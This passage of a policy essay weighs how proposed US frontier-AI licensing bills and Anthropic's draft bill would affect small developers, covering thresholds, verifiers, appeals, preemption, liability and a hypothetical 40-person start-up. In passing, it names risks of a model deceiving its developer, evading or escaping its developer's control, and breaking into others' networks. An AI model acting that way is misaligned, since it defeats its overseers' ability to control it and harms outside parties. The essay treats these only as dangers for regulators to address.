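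Congress or an agency would also have to update the threshold. Congress is slow, and an agency could change the threshold to favour a particular company. As a compromise, the agency could review the threshold every year, publish its evidence and give developers six months' notice of any change. Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run in the industry, for instance by covering any model that used at least a tenth as much computing. As the frontier advanced, the rules would stop covering developers that were far enough behind it. However, a model that can help someone make a virus does not become safer because a better model exists, so a relative threshold works only for dangers that defenders learn to handle over time.

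The SAFE AI draft's limits on growth raise a similar problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could require developers to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing a model. If every company had to keep to the same growth rate, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the limit lasted. For example, if a developer scoring 80 on some test and a rival scoring 100 both improved by 10% in a year, they would reach 88 and 110, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 22. A ceiling on the level of capability, set at the same height for every company, would slow the leader and let followers catch up.

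### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

Published criteria help newcomers most, but how much depends on whether they require a result or a method. A rule could require that a model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts by expert attackers, which is a result, or that the developer employ a security team of 20, which is a method. A company with 40 employees might achieve the result but could hardly assign half its staff to security. Established developers have reason to prefer rules about methods, particularly the methods they already use. Officials may still need such rules where nobody knows how to measure the result, as with a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

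People disagree about who should write the criteria. In September a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter demanding that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. ARI (2026) published the letter, which also asked for mandatory independent audits. Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. Experts in such a body could revise a test within weeks, while an agency might need a year to change a regulation. But if the leading developers supply most of the experts, they will be writing the tests for their own models. American stockbrokers have faced this problem for decades. They must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission,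 and FINRA reserves three seats on its board for small firms. An AI body could do the same for small developers and add members from outside the industry. Small developers could still be outvoted, but they would learn of planned changes early and could object in public.

A deadline protects applicants only if something happens when officials miss it. If an agency can review two models a month but receives five, automatic approval would let three through unexamined each month, while automatic refusal would leave three more companies waiting because the agency is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, similarly argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a requirement for testing before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to carry it out.

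A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. AI regulators could likewise let a developer begin a small release to known customers if they don't object by a deadline, but require approval before the general release of a model with dangerous abilities. They would also have to define a complete application, or officials could restart the waiting period whenever they asked another question.

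Full FDA-style approval, which Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023, suits dangers that nobody could undo after release. But the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective for a particular disease, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. A regulator would never finish weighing the benefits and harms of them all. It could ask a narrower question, such as whether the model makes a listed catastrophe much more likely, and let customers judge ordinary quality.

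Appeals have to be quick to help a small company. Anthropic had other products to sell during its months in court against the Defense Department, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell while it waits. A panel of technical experts could settle most disputes about test results within two weeks, leaving the courts to handle disputes about the law. The safety risk is that the experts would know the applicant's staff, because the profession is so small, so they should have to declare their ties and publish their reasons.

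### Who tests the models and who pays

MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess a developer's models and practices. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June draft that led to FRONTIER would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, license these organisations. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed FRONTIER as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could lower the price of an assessment, which would help small developers in particular.

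Letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers could also lower the standard. Developers will be tempted to pick forgiving verifiers, and verifiers know this, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on a comparable system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. An AI test is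 also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney pollution.

Still, legislators writing AI laws could copy the scheme at little cost. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose the verifier. If each developer paid 0.01% of its revenue, a company with $10 billion in sales would contribute $1 million and one with $20 million would contribute $2,000. Another way to spare newcomers is to waive their fees. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a full drug application but can waive the fee for a small company's first one.

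Government testing avoids the risk that private assessors will compete to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from nothing. This supports the SAFE AI draft's approach while the market stays small. If 50 companies needed assessments, the agency might become a bottleneck, and newcomers would probably be assessed last. Evaluators working inside the companies would also be vulnerable to cultural capture.

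Ball would give private bodies a larger role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. To discourage lenient certification, the government could withdraw a negligent certifier's authority, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to choose a certifier with a solid reputation.

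The threat to withdraw a certifier's authority is believable against a small certifier, but much less so against one that has certified three of the five frontier developers. Withdrawing its authority would immediately expose all three to lawsuits, so officials might prefer to overlook its faults. Ball's plan could also put pressure on newcomers, because a start-up that could not afford a certificate would face risks that its larger competitors did not. Customers and investors might then insist on a certificate even though the law did not require one.

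### Anthropic's draft bill

A public dispute over the leniency problem began in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found one of the listed imminent dangers would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

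Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payment by results would not prevent this, because a developer could hire someone else the next year. Cheap audits would help small developers pay for compliance, but they would help careless developers of any size just as much.

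The draft would also make it difficult for the government to block a model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Even above that level, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

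This part of the draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June's sudden export controls. It would also protect other developers, including any small company that officials disliked, although a small company would find a federal lawsuit much harder to afford. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. After the events of 2026, neither fear was unreasonable. A law could address both by letting officials impose a short emergency halt of, say, two weeks and requiring them to persuade a judge before extending it.

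Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, drew the most criticism. The draft would displace state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. One national law saves every company the cost of following several state laws, but the largest developers would get the most relief because California's heaviest duties fall on them.

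Hashim did find improvements on FRONTIER, including provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

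The June draft of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which answers Bullock's main complaint but creates more paperwork for companies that operate nationally. States could reduce the paperwork by accepting the federal report and asking only for what it leaves out.

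### What officials may pass on

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the June draft's audits and data-sharing duties could put companies' trade secrets at risk. The risk is greatest for a small developer, because its whole value may lie in one training method and its verifier may also work for a much larger competitor.

The regulator can reduce the risk by keeping safety data and commercial data apart. Testers need access to the model and to the developer's own safety results, but they rarely need to know about prices, customers or planned products. A separate office could hold launch dates and schedule the reviews. Tests could run on the developer's machines, so that the model's files never leave them. The law should also bar officials who buy AI for the government from seeing what the testers learn, because a department that knows a supplier's weaknesses could use that knowledge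 in a contract dispute.

Some facts belong in both categories, such as a model's success at a long hacking task. Testers must be free to record them, so separation has to depend partly on penalties for anyone who passes them to a competitor.

Officials should share safety lessons more widely than commercial information, including with developers that have no licence. After each review, they could publish a short account of which evidence persuaded them and which tests were useless. In Stern's study, published guidelines sped up medical device approvals. If a detail would help an attacker, officials could share it only with vetted security staff, including staff at companies still waiting for a licence.

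Sharing lessons lets later developers benefit from tests they didn't pay for, so a developer with a new kind of model may wait for somebody else to go first. The regulator could offset this by paying for the extra tests that such a model needs. It could pay for companies of any size, since the whole industry and the public benefit from the results.

### Competition authorities and expiry dates

A safety regulator has little reason to notice the companies that its rules keep out. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers do have a reason to notice them, and Congress could give them a formal part in writing the rules. Congress gave the Justice Department a similar role in a 1996 law, which required the Federal Communications Commission to consult the department and give its opinion "substantial weight" when deciding whether regional telephone companies could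 sell long-distance calls.

Competition authorities could review each proposed standard before it took effect and ask whether a cheaper requirement would give the same protection. They could also report every year on how many companies applied, withdrew or never finished an application. They should not have a veto over the safety decision on a particular model, because competition lawyers are not well placed to judge a jailbreak. Reviewing every model would also add weeks to the process, and the delay would be especially hard on new companies.

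A licence that expires after three years makes an established company meet current requirements instead of relying on an approval it won under easier ones. Renewal costs money, but incumbents have to pay as well as newcomers. The licensing law itself could also expire, which would make Congress reconsider whether the danger still justifies the burden. The risk is that the law lapses by accident, as the 2015 law on cyber threat information has more than once. Legislators could require an independent evaluation a year before the expiry date, and keep existing licences valid for some months if Congress missed the deadline.

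The delay before a licensing law takes effect also needs attention. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues called the draft's biggest problem, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If training costs keep halving every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train when the law passes would cost about $21 million by the time those measures apply. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described the proposal as built to adapt as the technology changes, and its thresholds would need to be adjusted before the first company applied for a licence.

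### A 40-person applicant

A hypothetical company has 40 employees and $20 million in annual revenue. It has trained one model, slightly above the computing threshold, and spends $2 million a month on staff and computing.

According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft behind FRONTIER counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. California's and New York's laws use revenue only to identify large developers. If FRONTIER included the June minimum, it would place no duties on a company whose revenue was $50 million or less, however dangerous its model was. This would make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but it would be poor for safety.

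If the company grew to $60 million in revenue, it would become a frontier developer, though it would still be far below the June draft's threshold for a large developer, which Roll Call reported as $500 million. It would face audits, have to report hazards that the verifier found, and risk a penalty of $1 million for each violation, or 1.7% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same penalty is 0.005%, so it would barely deter the developers whose models matter most.

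A sharp revenue limit can also discourage growth. If an audit costs $2 million a year, a company that crosses the limit by growing from $49 million to $51 million in revenue spends all the extra revenue on the audit. Duties that increase gradually with size would avoid this but would make the law more complicated.

MONITOR would require the company to get approval before releasing a covered model. If a verifier took two months and charged $1 million, and the regulator then took a month to decide, the three-month wait would cost the company $6 million. The approval would then cost $7 million in all, or 35% of a year's revenue. If the regulator worked alongside the verifier, both finished within a month, and a central fund paid for the test, the cost would fall to $2 million without the test becoming any easier to pass.

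The company would also have to find a verifier. If only four existed, the largest developers could book them for most of the year, even if they didn't mean to shut anyone out. A rule that verifiers take applicants in the order they apply would prevent this. Being refused a licence would be a bigger danger, because with $10 million in the bank and no income from the model, the company could last only five months, and an appeal would take six. Under FRONTIER, it could keep selling the model unless officials acted to block it.

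Permanent on-site monitors would be a poor fit for a company with 40 employees, since three monitors would mean one for every 13 people. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies, not only at willing ones. For a company with a single model, officials would learn most of what they needed to know by visiting for a few days before each release.

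### The case against any licence

Some opponents, including the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reject licensing altogether rather than try to improve it. They argue that a licence requirement protects established companies however carefully legislators write it, because those companies will lobby over every later amendment. Those amendments could remove better criteria and deadlines without removing the power to refuse a licence. These opponents would rather punish actual harm under existing laws on fraud, negligence and defective products, which apply to companies of every size and do not delay launches.

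This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms. If a model gives bad tax advice, the customer can sue, and the developer can pay. The argument is weaker for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. The 40-person company could not pay $1 billion in damages, and even the largest developers could not pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

Liability can still add to the other rules. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as breaking into another company's network. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise saw liability for severe harm as what gives a developer's other duties consequences, but noted that the proposal it examined stated this only as a principle. To make liability effective for companies with few assets, legislators could require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then examine each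 model and decide which developers to cover. A start-up that every insurer turned down would be unable to operate, and it would have no published criteria to consult and no right of appeal.
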